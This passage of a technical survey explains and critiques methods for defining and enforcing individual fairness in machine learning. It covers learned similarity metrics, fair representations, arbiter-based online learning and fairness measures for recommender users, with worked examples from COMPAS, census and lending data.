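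FACE used 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as its comparable group. EXPLORE used 50,000 pairs of these names as comparable pairs, and 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word as incomparable pairs. With ordinary distances, all seven unwanted associations were statistically significant. FACE, using 50 directions, and EXPLORE each removed five of the seven, and both kept the three harmless associations. Two earlier methods for correcting word embeddings removed none of the seven.

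"Removed" here means that an association was no longer statistically significant. On a standardised scale, the association of male names with careers fell from 1.69 to 0.53 with FACE and to 0.25 with EXPLORE, so some of it probably remained. The choice of $k$ also mattered. With 3 directions, FACE removed four of the unwanted associations, but with 10 it removed only three.

Neither method removed the association of male words with mathematics and female words with the arts. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding groups of comparable gendered words, such as "he" and "she". FACE can correct only the kinds of difference that appear within the groups it is given, so the designer still has to think of the right groups.

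The names are a favourable case because a person decided that they should all count alike, and the biased text only showed which directions to remove. Few people would dispute that decision for résumé screening.

### Training a model with the learned distance

A distance doesn't change any decisions until someone trains a model to respect it. For this, Mukherjee and colleagues use SenSR (Sensitive Subspace Robustness), which Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, modelled on a well-known kind of experiment. To test employers for racial discrimination, researchers send out similar résumés under different names and compare the responses. SenSR runs a version of this test throughout training. For each record $x$ with recorded outcome $y$, it looks for the altered record

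$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \left[\, \ell(x', y) - \lambda\, d^2(x, x') \,\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error on the altered record, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. Changes in the removed directions carry no penalty, so the search can make them freely. The model then trains on the altered record as if its outcome were still $y$, and the process repeats. A model trained this way can't gain much accuracy by using the removed directions.

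Yurochkin and colleagues tried this on a model that rates words as positive or negative. They compared its average raw scores for European American and African American names, and its scores for the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food".

| Training | Accuracy | Gap between names | Gap between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 4.10 |
| SenSR, directions from New York baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
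| SenSR, directions from the 94 names used in the test | 93% | 0.11 | 1.11 |

Learning the distance from the test's own names instead of the baby names made the gap between names smaller, but it made the gap between sentences nearly five times as large. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting. An auditor who checks a learned distance only on the examples used to learn it will therefore get too favourable a result.

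### When the recorded outcome defines similarity

Mukherjee and colleagues then applied EXPLORE to people in the Adult census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. No list of comparable people existed, so they made one from the records. They called two people comparable if they were in the same income class and of opposite sex, and incomparable if they were in different income classes. After fitting the matrix, they also removed the direction that best predicts a person's sex, then trained a neural network with SenSR.

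| Training | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.848 |
| SenSR with sensitive directions only | 78.9% | 0.934 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE | 79.4% | 0.966 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy for high earners and its accuracy for low earners. To measure spouse consistency, the researchers make two copies of each record, one listing the person as a husband and the other as a wife, and count how often the predictions match. The predictions differed for 15% of people with the ordinary network and 3% with the network trained with EXPLORE.

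Most of this improvement didn't require learned similarity. The middle row uses only three sensitive directions, which are sex, race, and the combination of other features that best predicts sex. EXPLORE added 0.032 to a gain of 0.086.

The more serious problem is that whether two people count as comparable depends on their recorded outcomes. Suppose a woman and a man do the same work equally well, but their employer pays her $45,000 and him $55,000. The training data label them incomparable because only he earns more than $50,000, so the unequal pay is treated as evidence that they differ. According to *iFair*, 12% of the women in these records earn more than $50,000, compared with 31% of the men. If we rank the women and the men separately by income and pair those of equal rank, 19% of the pairs have a man above $50,000 and a woman below it. EXPLORE's labels would make all of these pairs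 incomparable.

SenSR adds a similar restriction by treating any two people with different recorded outcomes as infinitely far apart. If a bank uses SenSR to train a model on its past loan decisions, a woman it wrongly rejected can never count as similar to a man it accepted. SenSR can stop the model from reacting to her sex, but still trains it to reproduce the rejection.

Past data can carry past injustice into a similarity function even when the algorithm works as intended. This matters most when the outcome is an earlier decision about people, such as a salary or a loan, and less when it is a fact that the decision maker didn't create, such as whether a tumour was malignant. Spouse consistency can't reveal the problem, because it compares each person only with a copy of herself.

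### Representing people by prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) had already warned in *Learning Fair Representations* that systems trained on historical data "will naturally inherit the past biases". The team, which included Dwork, wanted to avoid assuming that a measure of distance between people was already available. Their method replaces each person's record with a new description, meant to contain as little information as possible about whether that person belongs to a protected group. Later work calls this description a fair representation.

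The new description uses a small set of prototypes, which are invented typical people. An applicant's probability of belonging to prototype $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{-d(x, v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x, v_j)}},$$

where $d(x, v_k)$ is her distance from that prototype. Suppose there are two prototypes, with acceptance chances of 90% and 20%. An applicant at distance 1 from the first and 2 from the second belongs to them with probabilities of 73% and 27%, so her own chance is 71%. A slightly different applicant, at distances 1.1 and 1.9, gets 68%. People with similar records get similar chances because the probabilities change gradually.

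The algorithm chooses the prototypes, their acceptance chances and the weight of each feature in the distance, and balances three aims:

- Each prototype should have the same average probability in the protected group as among everyone else.
- It should be possible to reconstruct each person's original record approximately from the prototypes.
- The decisions should match the recorded outcomes.

If the algorithm fully achieves the first aim, the two groups have equal acceptance rates, because each person's chance is a weighted average over the prototypes. The weight given to each attribute can also differ between groups. On the Adult data, never having married counted for more among women than among men. This allows for cases like the one Dwork and colleagues described, in which the same evidence means different things in different communities.

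On three datasets, Zemel and colleagues made the gap in acceptance rates very small while keeping accuracy fairly high. They also reported better consistency than the rival methods, although their paper printed the faulty version of the consistency formula.

This method does counter inherited bias between groups, since equal rates override any gap in the past outcomes. But it also removes real differences. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the outcome may be genuinely related to group membership, and they want a future framework that doesn't force equality or quotas. Within each group, the algorithm still learns from the recorded outcomes, so if a college's past admissions favoured rich applicants of every race, equal rates for each race wouldn't correct that.

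*iFair* also uses prototypes but drops the requirement of equal rates. It is designed to keep the distance between any two people's new descriptions close to their original distance on the non-protected features. When the researchers tuned it to balance predictive performance against consistency, consistency rose by 6% and accuracy fell by 10% on COMPAS. The respective changes were 3.3% and 7% on the census data, and 9% and 1.3% on German credit records.

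*iFair* determines similarity from the recorded features, so it cannot correct for a gap between groups in those records. If unequal schooling has lowered one group's test scores, the distances between people will include that gap, and the algorithm is designed to preserve those distances. The paper says that designers should ideally consider features closely tied to ethnicity, such as where someone lives, but that they usually do not specify these.

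### Spreading a few known similarities

Some designers have reliable similarity judgments for a few pairs and nothing for the rest. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, use a network, such as a record of who is connected to whom, to extend those judgments to more pairs. Their algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. It trains a neural network on the main task, with a penalty for giving different outputs to pairs known to be similar.
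2. A second model uses those outputs to predict which other pairs are similar. The algorithm adds the most probable ones to the known pairs, together with some pairs chosen at random.

The random pairs help the algorithm reach people beyond those it started with. In most of the tests without random pairs, everyone in the final set of pairs had been in the original set. When random pairs were added, at least 40% of the people in the final set were new. A random pair will often wrongly match two different people, but this error is relatively safe. It pushes the model to treat them alike, which may reduce accuracy but doesn't permit unequal treatment of similar people.

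The main results compare FairExpand with an ordinary network. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and bias is the total difference in outputs between test pairs, weighted by how similar each pair is.

| Data | F1, ordinary | F1, FairExpand | Bias, ordinary | Bias, FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 | 0.78 | 32,624 | 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 | 0.81 | 62,277 | 5,712 |
| Flickr | 0.51 | 0.42 | 10,506 | 41 |
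| Pubmed | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2,094 | 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.85 | 360 | 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 | 0.76 | 111 | 77 |

Bias fell by more than 90% on the first three datasets, but F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.14. On the other three, bias fell by about 30% and accuracy hardly changed.

In these tests, Salganik and colleagues calculated the "true" similarity from the recorded features rather than from human judgments, using the angle between two lists of numbers. They then hid most of it. The experiments therefore show that FairExpand can partly recover a similarity function that was already in the data. With real experts, FairExpand would spread their mistakes along with their good judgments. If the experts compared people only within their own racial groups, the second model would have no examples of similarity across groups to learn from, and might find such pairs mainly by chance.

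### Borrowing similarity from a language model

Text embeddings are an even easier source, because a trained language model can calculate a distance between any two texts. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used them to pair up 1,273 questions from a US medical exam benchmark. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B each question together with its nearest neighbour and told it that similar cases should get similar decisions. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 68% when the model answered one question at a time.

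In one pair, a 62-year-old man and a 58-year-old woman both have joint disease and low blood counts after starting a new drug, and the same medicine would have prevented the problem in both. This is a sensible use of similarity, but the method compares exam questions rather than people, and the results don't measure how consistently the model treated similar cases. The paired prompt also included an instruction to list the decisive clinical facts, and a second prompt was used to review any conflicting answers. Without a trial of the same prompts on randomly paired questions, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from similarity.

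Using such embeddings to compare real patients or job applicants would be riskier. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, ordinary distances between word embeddings contained all seven unwanted associations, so two applications that differ only in the applicant's name might be placed apart. A designer could remove the name directions with FACE, but only after someone decided that names shouldn't count. Embeddings can also miss small but important differences. Two patient notes may differ only in that one records a penicillin allergy, but those patients may need different drugs. Platforms that infer which users are alike from their clicks also depend on such learned distances.

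### Matching people by rank

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), who had also developed *iFair*, address inherited bias more directly in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*. They argue that a similarity function shouldn't rely only on recorded features or outcomes, since fairness is meant to correct injustices that the training data don't reveal. They supplement these data with a list of pairs of people who are equally deserving.

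When people from different groups are hard to compare, the method ranks each group separately and links people of equal rank. For example, researchers in machine learning tend to collect more citations than researchers in programming languages. A hiring committee could link the top tenth of one field with the top tenth of the other, even if those in machine learning have 4,000 citations each and those in programming languages have 900.

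The algorithm then gives each person a new list of numbers $z$. It chooses these lists to minimise

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{i,j} \|z_i - z_j\|^2\, W^X_{ij} \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i,j} \|z_i - z_j\|^2\, W^F_{ij}.$$

$W^X_{ij}$ is large when two people are close neighbours in the recorded features, and $W^F_{ij}$ is 1 when they are linked as equally deserving. The designer sets $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 to decide which source counts for more. A further constraint prevents the algorithm from giving everyone the same list. Creating the links requires knowing people's groups, which discrimination law may restrict, but the method can place new people using their ordinary features alone.

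Among the four SAT takers, linking people with equal ranks would pair Ada with Bea and Alec with Bob, the same pairs that are at distance zero if there is no underlying difference between the groups. It would also link the 19% of census pairs that EXPLORE's labels make incomparable. The two methods can produce opposite results from the same incomes because Lahoti and colleagues assume that the gap between the groups shouldn't count.

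They tested the method on COMPAS, using the commercial tool's risk scores to rank African American defendants and all other defendants separately. A classifier trained on the new representation had nearly equal error rates for the two groups and predicted that nearly equal shares of each would reoffend. The method lowered overall AUC by a few percentage points. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random person who was re-arrested above a random person who wasn't. As $\gamma$ rose, AUC improved for African American defendants and fell slightly for the others. Consistency between linked defendants was about as good as with the other representation methods, so the clearest gains were in group fairness.

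Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that the links ignore defendants' true risk. In these records, 55% of the African American defendants were re-arrested, compared with 41% of the others. Even if the ranking within each group were perfect, 14% of the links would pair someone who was re-arrested with someone who wasn't. The arrest records don't show whether the gap comes from heavier policing of black neighbourhoods or from a real difference in offending. If it comes from policing, these pairs may well be equally risky, and linking them corrects an injustice. If it comes from offending, the method treats people of different risk as the same.

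For the same reason, the loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. AUC measures agreement with recorded arrests, so it can fall because the method corrects for bias in the records or because it makes worse predictions. Lahoti and colleagues could tell these two causes apart only in an invented admissions dataset, where they had inflated one group's scores. On that dataset, the method was more accurate than a classifier trained on the original data.

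A second test on real data used human ratings and didn't need separate rankings. Lahoti and colleagues collected residents' reviews of safety in about 1,500 US communities, and linked places with the same rating. Consistency improved between linked communities but fell between communities with similar records, and AUC also fell. The reviews may be biased, because people tend to think well of where they live. The method could work with fewer ratings, though, as consistency between linked communities was 59% with a tenth of the ratings and 68% with all of them.

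### Who compares people from different groups?

Dwork and colleagues thought that comparisons across groups may need human insight, and they suggested combining it with machine learning. An algorithm would first learn the distances between members of the majority. Human insight would then guide the choice of a majority counterpart for each minority member, and the counterpart's position would determine the minority member's distances from everyone else.

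Matching by rank is similar, but Lahoti and colleagues don't trust people to choose the counterparts. They argue that widespread bias may mislead even well-meaning judges when they compare a black defendant with a white one, and that it affects rankings within a group less. That seems plausible for bias against a whole group, since shifting every member's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. But ranking within groups doesn't correct bias inside a group, for instance if the tool overstates the risk of poor defendants of every race.

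Equal-rank matching doesn't remove human judgment either. It replaces thousands of separate comparisons with one rule, that people of equal rank within their groups are equally deserving, and someone has to decide whether that rule suits the case. The rule is easy to state publicly and to challenge. But if the groups differ in what matters for the decision, the rule is systematically wrong, whereas a person judging one pair at a time might notice an exception.

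## Can fairness be enforced without a similarity function?

A loan officer who can't say how alike Ann and Cal are may still be sure it's unfair to give one a 90% chance of a loan and the other 20%. Several methods rely on such judgments about particular decisions, so nobody has to write down a similarity function. Others use a limited number of distances, or start from a finished model and work backwards.

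### Learning from complaints

In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't quantify it. Every day, a bank receives a batch of loan applications, and an algorithm sets each applicant's chance of a loan. The regulator then identifies every pair of applicants whose chances were too far apart, without saying by how much. The bank also sees how profitable its loans turn out to be.

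The arbiter's complaints follow a hidden similarity function, which Gillen and colleagues assume is a Mahalanobis distance. This assumption lets the algorithm use complaints about one pair of applicants to learn about others, because the same unknown matrix determines every distance. Each day it works as follows:

1. It estimates the distance between every two applicants in the batch.
2. It picks the chances that promise the most profit while keeping every gap within the estimated distance.
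3. If the arbiter flags a pair, its estimated distance was too large. If she accepts a pair whose gap was exactly as large as the estimate allowed, the estimate was not too large.
4. It ignores every other pair, since her silence about a small gap doesn't show whether she would have accepted a larger one.

For example, suppose the algorithm estimates the distance between Ann and Cal as 0.5 and gives them chances of 80% and 30%. If the arbiter objects, their true distance is below 0.5. If she later accepts a gap of 0.25 between their chances, the true distance is at least 0.25.

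Gillen and colleagues measure the bank's losses against the best policy that never breaks the hidden fairness condition. Over $T$ days, the total loss grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. With $k$ applicants a day and $m$ features, the number of violations larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to

$$k^2 m^2 \log(m/\varepsilon).$$

This limit doesn't depend on $T$, so serious violations must eventually stop, even if an adversary picks the applicants. But the limit can be very high. With 10 applicants a day, 20 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expression comes to about 300,000, before multiplying by an unknown constant. At one violation a day, a bank would take more than 800 years to reach that number. The algorithm may commit far fewer violations in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

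The guarantee also covers only people who apply on the same day. If the bank rejects Ann on Monday and accepts someone identical on Tuesday, the arbiter has nothing to flag. Gillen and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that an algorithm should be allowed to improve on choices it made before it had learned anything about the arbiter's standard. They add that if the condition applied across days, no algorithm could guarantee both shrinking average losses and a shrinking rate of violations.

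### One complaint at a time

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, drop the Mahalanobis assumption and ask the arbiter for only one unfairly treated pair per round. Her hidden distances need only be nonnegative and symmetric, so they can violate the triangle inequality and even change from one round to the next.

Their algorithm in effect treats a complaint as extra training examples in which the right answer was to reject the applicant who did better and accept the one who did worse. An ordinary learning algorithm can then learn from these examples without estimating distances. The number of extra classification errors and the number of rounds with a violation both grow roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constant factors, that means 100 rounds with a violation out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million.

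If the applicants are random draws from one population, the average of all the decision rules used so far is also approximately fair to new people. After $T$ rounds, at most a fraction of about $1/T^{1/4}$ of random pairs have a gap that exceeds the permitted one by more than about $1/T^{1/4}$. After 10,000 rounds, both numbers are about 0.1.

A failure rate of 10% offers limited reassurance, because most random pairs are so different that almost any treatment of them is allowed. If only 5% of pairs count as similar, every similar pair could be a violation without the failure rate exceeding 10%. Reducing the failure rate to 1% would take about 100 million rounds.

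The arbiter has to name only one pair, so she can stop as soon as she finds a violation. But to report that there are none, she has to check every pair, and a batch of 100 applicants has 4,950. She also has to see each applicant's chance of a loan, because the final decisions don't show whether that chance was 60% or 90%.

### Several arbiters

In *Monotone Individual Fairness*, Bechavod (2024) extends the method to a panel whose members may disagree. The panel can use any voting rule under which an extra objection never cancels a finding of violation. This excludes, for instance, a rule that finds a violation only if exactly one member objects.

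Suppose three arbiters put two applicants 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 apart, and each objects to any gap larger than that distance.

| Objections needed | The panel objects to gaps above |
|---|---|
| One | 0.1 |
| Two | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.4 |

On this pair, the panel's verdict under each rule matches that of one of its members. Under majority rule, that member is the middle arbiter, who may be a different person for the next pair. Bechavod proves that the panel matches a single member on any given pair under all such rules, so an algorithm designed for one arbiter can also work for a panel. The voting rule can matter as much as the arbiters. In the example, the permitted gap is four times as large when all three must object as when one objection is enough.

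Bechavod's algorithm also needs far less computation than earlier ones, which had to solve $T$ training problems in every round. Its losses grow with $\sqrt{T}$ and its violations with $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 in a million rounds. Bechavod calls this an improvement on the best known bounds for algorithms of this practical kind, although the 2020 paper had stated a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for violations too. Real lenders learn whether someone repays only if they accept that person, and in this setting the limit on violations rises to about $T^{5/6}$, or 100,000 in a million rounds.

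Fewer violations don't always mean better decisions, as Shah shows with risk scores for the COMPAS defendants. In one model, 22% of the protected pairs that Shah checked had scores too far apart. Training the model with stricter tolerances cut this to 3.4% and lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. Shah then moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, which eliminated the violations without changing accuracy.

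This works because every defendant stays on the same side of 0.5. Two similar defendants with scores of 0.40 and 0.60 get new scores of 0.49 and 0.51. Few arbiters would notice that gap, but a court that treats everyone above 0.5 as high-risk still gives the two opposite labels. The scores also become almost useless as probabilities. If the court drew its decisions at random from the scores, as Dwork and colleagues intended, the trick would make nearly every decision a coin toss. An arbiter therefore needs to compare the treatment people receive, which may differ from the model's output.

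### Fairness on average over many sets of pairs

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), Kim, Reingold and Rothblum instead have experts give numerical distances, but only for a random sample of pairs. These distances may contain errors, as long as they are right on average. Kim and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the similarity function, so the sample may be far too small to learn it.

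A limited sample can't protect every pair, unless the system treats everyone alike, because any pair outside the sample might be at distance zero. Kim and colleagues therefore require fairness on average. The designer chooses a collection $C$ of sets of pairs, such as all pairs of a nurse and a teacher who both rent their homes. A system $f$ satisfies metric multifairness if, for every set $S$ in the collection,

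$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim S}\,|f(x) - f(x')| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim S}\, d(x,x') + \tau.$$

Within a set, the average gap in treatment may exceed the average distance by at most a small allowance $\tau$.

The collection has to be rich. Suppose it contains only the set of all pairs that match a member of one racial group with a member of another, and one group has better credit on average. The average distance in that set is large, so a lender could treat everyone in the group with better credit more favourably, including its unqualified members. Adding a set that pairs the qualified members of each group would prevent this, since those pairs are close together. Nobody needs to know in advance which sets contain similar people. Kim and colleagues suggest including every set defined by a simple rule, such as a combination of a few features or a short decision tree.

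A rich collection costs surprisingly little in expert time. If every set contains at least a share $\gamma$ of the sampled pairs, the number of distances needed is roughly

$$\frac{\log(|C|/\delta)}{\gamma\,\tau^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a million sets, with $\gamma = 0.05$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 34,000, ignoring constant and smaller factors. Going from a million sets to a million million less than doubles it. But small groups are expensive, because halving $\gamma$ doubles the number of distances.

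This guarantee protects a single applicant much less than the Lipschitz condition does. Suppose a set contains 100 equally likely pairs, each 0.05 apart, and $\tau$ is zero. The lender may treat 95 pairs identically and, in each of the other five, accept one person and reject the other, because the average difference in treatment is still 0.05. Ann could be the rejected person in all five pairs, even though each of the five accepted people is almost identical to her.

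Kim and colleagues prove that most pairs in a set of similar people get some protection. In this example, at least three quarters of the pairs have a gap no more than 0.2 above their distance, but Ann can't tell whether her own pairs are among them. She also can no longer prove a violation by pointing to one other applicant, and being able to do that was the main attraction of comparing individuals.

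### Asking which pairs deserve equal treatment

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) replace distances with direct questions about pairs of people. For each pair, a respondent can say that the system must treat the two alike, that A must do at least as well as B, that B must do at least as well as A, or that no constraint is needed. The one-sided answers partly address Ben-David and colleagues' objection that the Lipschitz condition ignores which person fares worse. The answers don't have to be consistent, and different respondents' answers may conflict.

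The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that respects these answers, up to a permitted gap between the chances of two people who must be treated alike. If the permitted gap is 0, their chances must be identical, and if it is 1, the answers have no effect.

Jung and colleagues tried this with 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 pairs of COMPAS defendants and said whether the two in each pair should get equal treatment. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether the defendant was re-arrested. They produced 1,432 constraints, or about 33 each. If each constraint is a separate pair, the students asked for equal treatment in two thirds of the cases, even though the pairs were random.

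The algorithm enforced each student's constraints separately. Without constraints, the best classifier was wrong about 32% of defendants. For some students, the algorithm could remove most of the unfairness with only slightly more errors. For others, nothing worked better than mixing the unconstrained classifier with random predictions, and the error rate rose as high as 50%.

That worst figure probably overstates how much fairness reduces accuracy. A classifier that predicts the same thing for everyone satisfies every demand for equal treatment, and since 46% of these defendants were re-arrested, predicting that no one will be re-arrested is wrong only 46% of the time. The algorithm relies on a learning heuristic, so it may not have found the most accurate classifier that those students' demands allowed.

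The more constraints a student set, the higher the error rate tended to be, with a correlation of 0.69 at a permitted gap of 0.3. But error rates still differed by nearly 8 percentage points among students with about 16 constraints, so the number of constraints doesn't explain all the variation. The correlation was weaker, at 0.49, when counting only constraints that pair a defendant who was re-arrested with one who wasn't, even though these might be expected to add the most errors. Some of the variation may come from which 50 pairs each student happened to see.

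Jung and colleagues also pooled all the constraints. The most accurate classifier violated them by about 25% on average, and the researchers infer that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. That follows if the classifier treats some pairs in opposite ways and the rest identically, but the same average could come from smaller violations spread over many more pairs.

The students were not affected by COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from their answers. The study still shows that people can express a usable standard of fairness without giving any distances. As in other COMPAS tests, some of the lost accuracy may come from correcting for bias in the arrest records.

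### Working backwards from a model

In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) start with a finished model rather than, as is usual, a similarity function. They calculate the strictest similarity function the model already satisfies, then let people decide whether that function is acceptable. They suspect that people find it easier to judge whether a similarity function is reasonable than to create one.

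They call a function minimal for a model if the model satisfies it and would violate any other function, from the same family, that never gives a larger distance and sometimes gives a smaller one. If every possible function is allowed, the minimal one is simply

$$d(x, y) = D(M(x), M(y)).$$

A lender that gives Ann a 90% chance of getting a loan and Cal a 40% chance satisfies a similarity function that sets the distance between them at 0.5. That function only restates how the lender treats them, so people learn nothing by inspecting it.

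Yeom and Fredrikson therefore allow only functions that combine weighted differences in the features. For a linear model, the minimal function then has a simple form, in which each feature's weight is the size of its coefficient in the model. Suppose a lender's score is 0.3, plus 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, minus 0.08 for every late payment. The minimal function is

$$0.01 \times |\text{income difference in thousands}| + 0.08 \times |\text{difference in late payments}|.$$

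People can then judge whether a late payment should count for as much as $8,000 of income. If race is a feature and its weight is zero, the lender isn't using race directly, although other features may still stand in for it.

The minimal function doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. It depends only on the sizes of the coefficients, so a lender that rewarded late payments instead of penalising them would have exactly the same function. The function can also put two people further apart than their scores are. An applicant with $8,000 more income and one more late payment than her neighbour gets the same score, but the function puts them 0.16 apart. For a linear model, publishing the coefficients would give people more information than publishing the function.

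Neural networks are harder because their minimal functions are difficult to compute. For these, Yeom and Fredrikson return to choosing the function first and making the model satisfy it. They use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a person's record many times, runs the network on each version, and reports how often it gives each answer. The noisy versions of two similar records overlap, so the two people's results can't differ much. Features with low weights get more noise, which limits their influence.

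This works for any network and any function of the chosen form. In tests on four datasets, networks smoothed with bell-shaped noise were roughly as accurate as a simple linear model or better. The clearest gain was in detecting epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings. The linear model was right 82.2% of the time and the original network 96.6%, and the smoothed network came within 0.2 percentage points of the original. On the other three datasets, which describe people, the original network was within 1.5 points of the linear model, so there was little to gain. The accuracy figures assume that the system always picks the likelier answer. Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge that doing so breaks the fairness guarantee, just as a court's cutoff does for Shah's compressed scores.

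They took the weights for these tests from a linear model trained on the same data, so on COMPAS the similarity function can inherit any bias in the arrest records.

### The function in the arbiter's head

An arbiter who complains consistently already has a similarity function. Suppose she objects to a gap of 40 or 30 percentage points between Ann and Cal, but not to a gap of 20. The largest gap she would accept is somewhere between 20 and 30 points, and that gap is the distance between them. Finding the largest acceptable gap for every pair would give a complete function, whether or not she could write it down.

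Mukherjee and colleagues accordingly see methods that rely on detecting violations as metric learning combined with enforcement. That describes Gillen and colleagues' algorithm, which estimates distances every day. Bechavod and colleagues' algorithm never estimates distances, but their arbiter still flags a pair by comparing the gap in the pair's treatment with a hidden distance. Jung and colleagues come closest to avoiding a similarity function, because their students only had to say which pairs must be treated equally, but those answers still amount to a crude one that puts some pairs at distance zero and sets no limit on the rest. Yeom and Fredrikson leave the judgment until the end, when a reviewer still has to decide whether a late payment should count for $8,000.

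Relying on a person's judgment of similarity instead of a written function has benefits. She never has to judge people who don't apply, or decide exactly how similar Bridget and Claire are if the college already gives them equal chances. Her judgments also don't have to fit a formula.

Scores may have to change more when the designer doesn't know which people the person judging fairness considers similar. Shah gives an example with four people whose scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One possible standard limits the gap between the lower two scores, and between the upper two, to 1/6. Another applies that limit only to the middle two. The designer can meet either standard alone without changing any score by more than 1/12. If the designer doesn't know which one applies and has to meet both, some score must change by 1/4, three times as much. With n people, the ratio can be as high as n − 1, though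 asking a few questions about who is similar may be enough to avoid this.

This also harms applicants, since the algorithm learns from a violation only after the bank has treated someone unfairly. Applicants can't inspect or challenge a standard that exists only in the arbiter's head. A bank could publish its record of complaints, but a record with no complaints may mean that the bank is fair or that the arbiter missed something. If she thinks black and white applicants are never comparable, she will never flag unequal treatment between them, and every guarantee based on her complaints will still hold. These methods therefore depend heavily on how an institution chooses its arbiters.

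## How do online platforms decide which users are similar?

A streaming service with millions of users has too many for an arbiter to compare, but it records what each one watches. Many recommenders, the systems that choose which films, songs or posts to show, count two users as similar if their records overlap.

Suppose Hana has watched four films. Ivo has also watched four, including two of Hana's. Jude has watched 14, including all four of Hana's. Two measures of this overlap are common. Jaccard similarity divides the number of films that both users have watched by the number that at least one of them has watched. Cosine similarity divides that same shared number by the square root of the product of the two users' totals. Both range from 0 to 1.

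| Pair | Films in common | Jaccard similarity | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana and Ivo | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.50 |
| Hana and Jude | 4 | 4/14 = 0.29 | 4/√(4 × 14) = 0.53 |

Ivo is more similar to Hana than Jude is under Jaccard similarity, but cosine similarity reverses the order. As with Euclidean distance, a designer who picks a formula by default also decides who counts as similar.

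Both formulas measure taste, which helps predict what Hana will enjoy but has little to do with how she should be treated. Two equally qualified nurses who have never watched the same film have a similarity of 0. If a platform used 1 minus similarity as the distance between users, the Lipschitz condition would allow it to always show a hospital's job advertisement to one nurse and never show it to the other.

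### Comparing the quality of recommendations

Even for film recommendations, it isn't obvious what similar treatment means. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) compares how well each user's recommendations suit her, using measures such as precision, the share of recommended items that are relevant to the user. Its version of the Lipschitz condition requires the gap between two users' scores to be no larger than the distance between the users.

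Researchers found that earlier measures of fairness to individual users accounted for either similarity or quality, but never both. Some measure how much recommendation quality varies across users, using the standard deviation or the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Others measure envy, which is how much better off a user would be with someone else's recommendations. Neither kind accounts for which users are similar. A measure called UF does, but it compares the items in two users' lists regardless of whether either user likes them. If two fans of crime dramas get different films and both love them, UF can still rate that as unfair.

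Rampisela and colleagues propose a score called Pairwise User unFairness, or PUF, which combines similarity and quality:

$$\text{PUF} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs } u,\,u'} \text{sim}(u, u') \times |S(u) - S(u')|.$$

Here $m$ is the number of users, $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of two users, and $S$ is the quality of a user's recommendations, from 0 to 1. The score is the average gap in quality, with each gap multiplied by the pair's similarity. A gap of 0.4 counts as 0.36 if the similarity is 0.9, but only 0.04 if it is 0.1. (The formula printed in the paper counts each pair twice, which doubles every score but doesn't change which recommender comes out fairest.)

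Suppose Hana and Kit have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with Lou. Two recommenders produce these results:

| | Hana's quality | Kit's quality | Lou's quality | Standard deviation | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Recommender B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The standard deviation is the same for both recommenders, but PUF is five times as high for Recommender A, which gives recommendations of very different quality to two users with nearly the same history.

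This may be too lenient towards Recommender B. Rampisela and colleagues argue that dissimilar users can't expect similar treatment, because some have unusual tastes that few items match. Unusual tastes explain why Lou is hard to serve, but Lou may pay the same subscription as Hana and could reasonably expect equally good recommendations.

The researchers tested PUF with seven recommenders on four datasets, one of music, one of videos and two of films. The fairest recommender according to PUF was never the fairest according to UF. PUF's rankings of the recommenders were closest to those based on the standard deviation, though the two usually differed somewhat.

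More accurate recommenders also tended to get worse PUF scores. On the smaller film dataset, the least precise recommender had the fairest PUF score, with a precision of about 11% compared with 15% for the most precise. When few recommendations succeed for anyone, users' results can't differ as much. A recommender that is equally bad for every user gets a perfect score, just as a bank that lends to nobody satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

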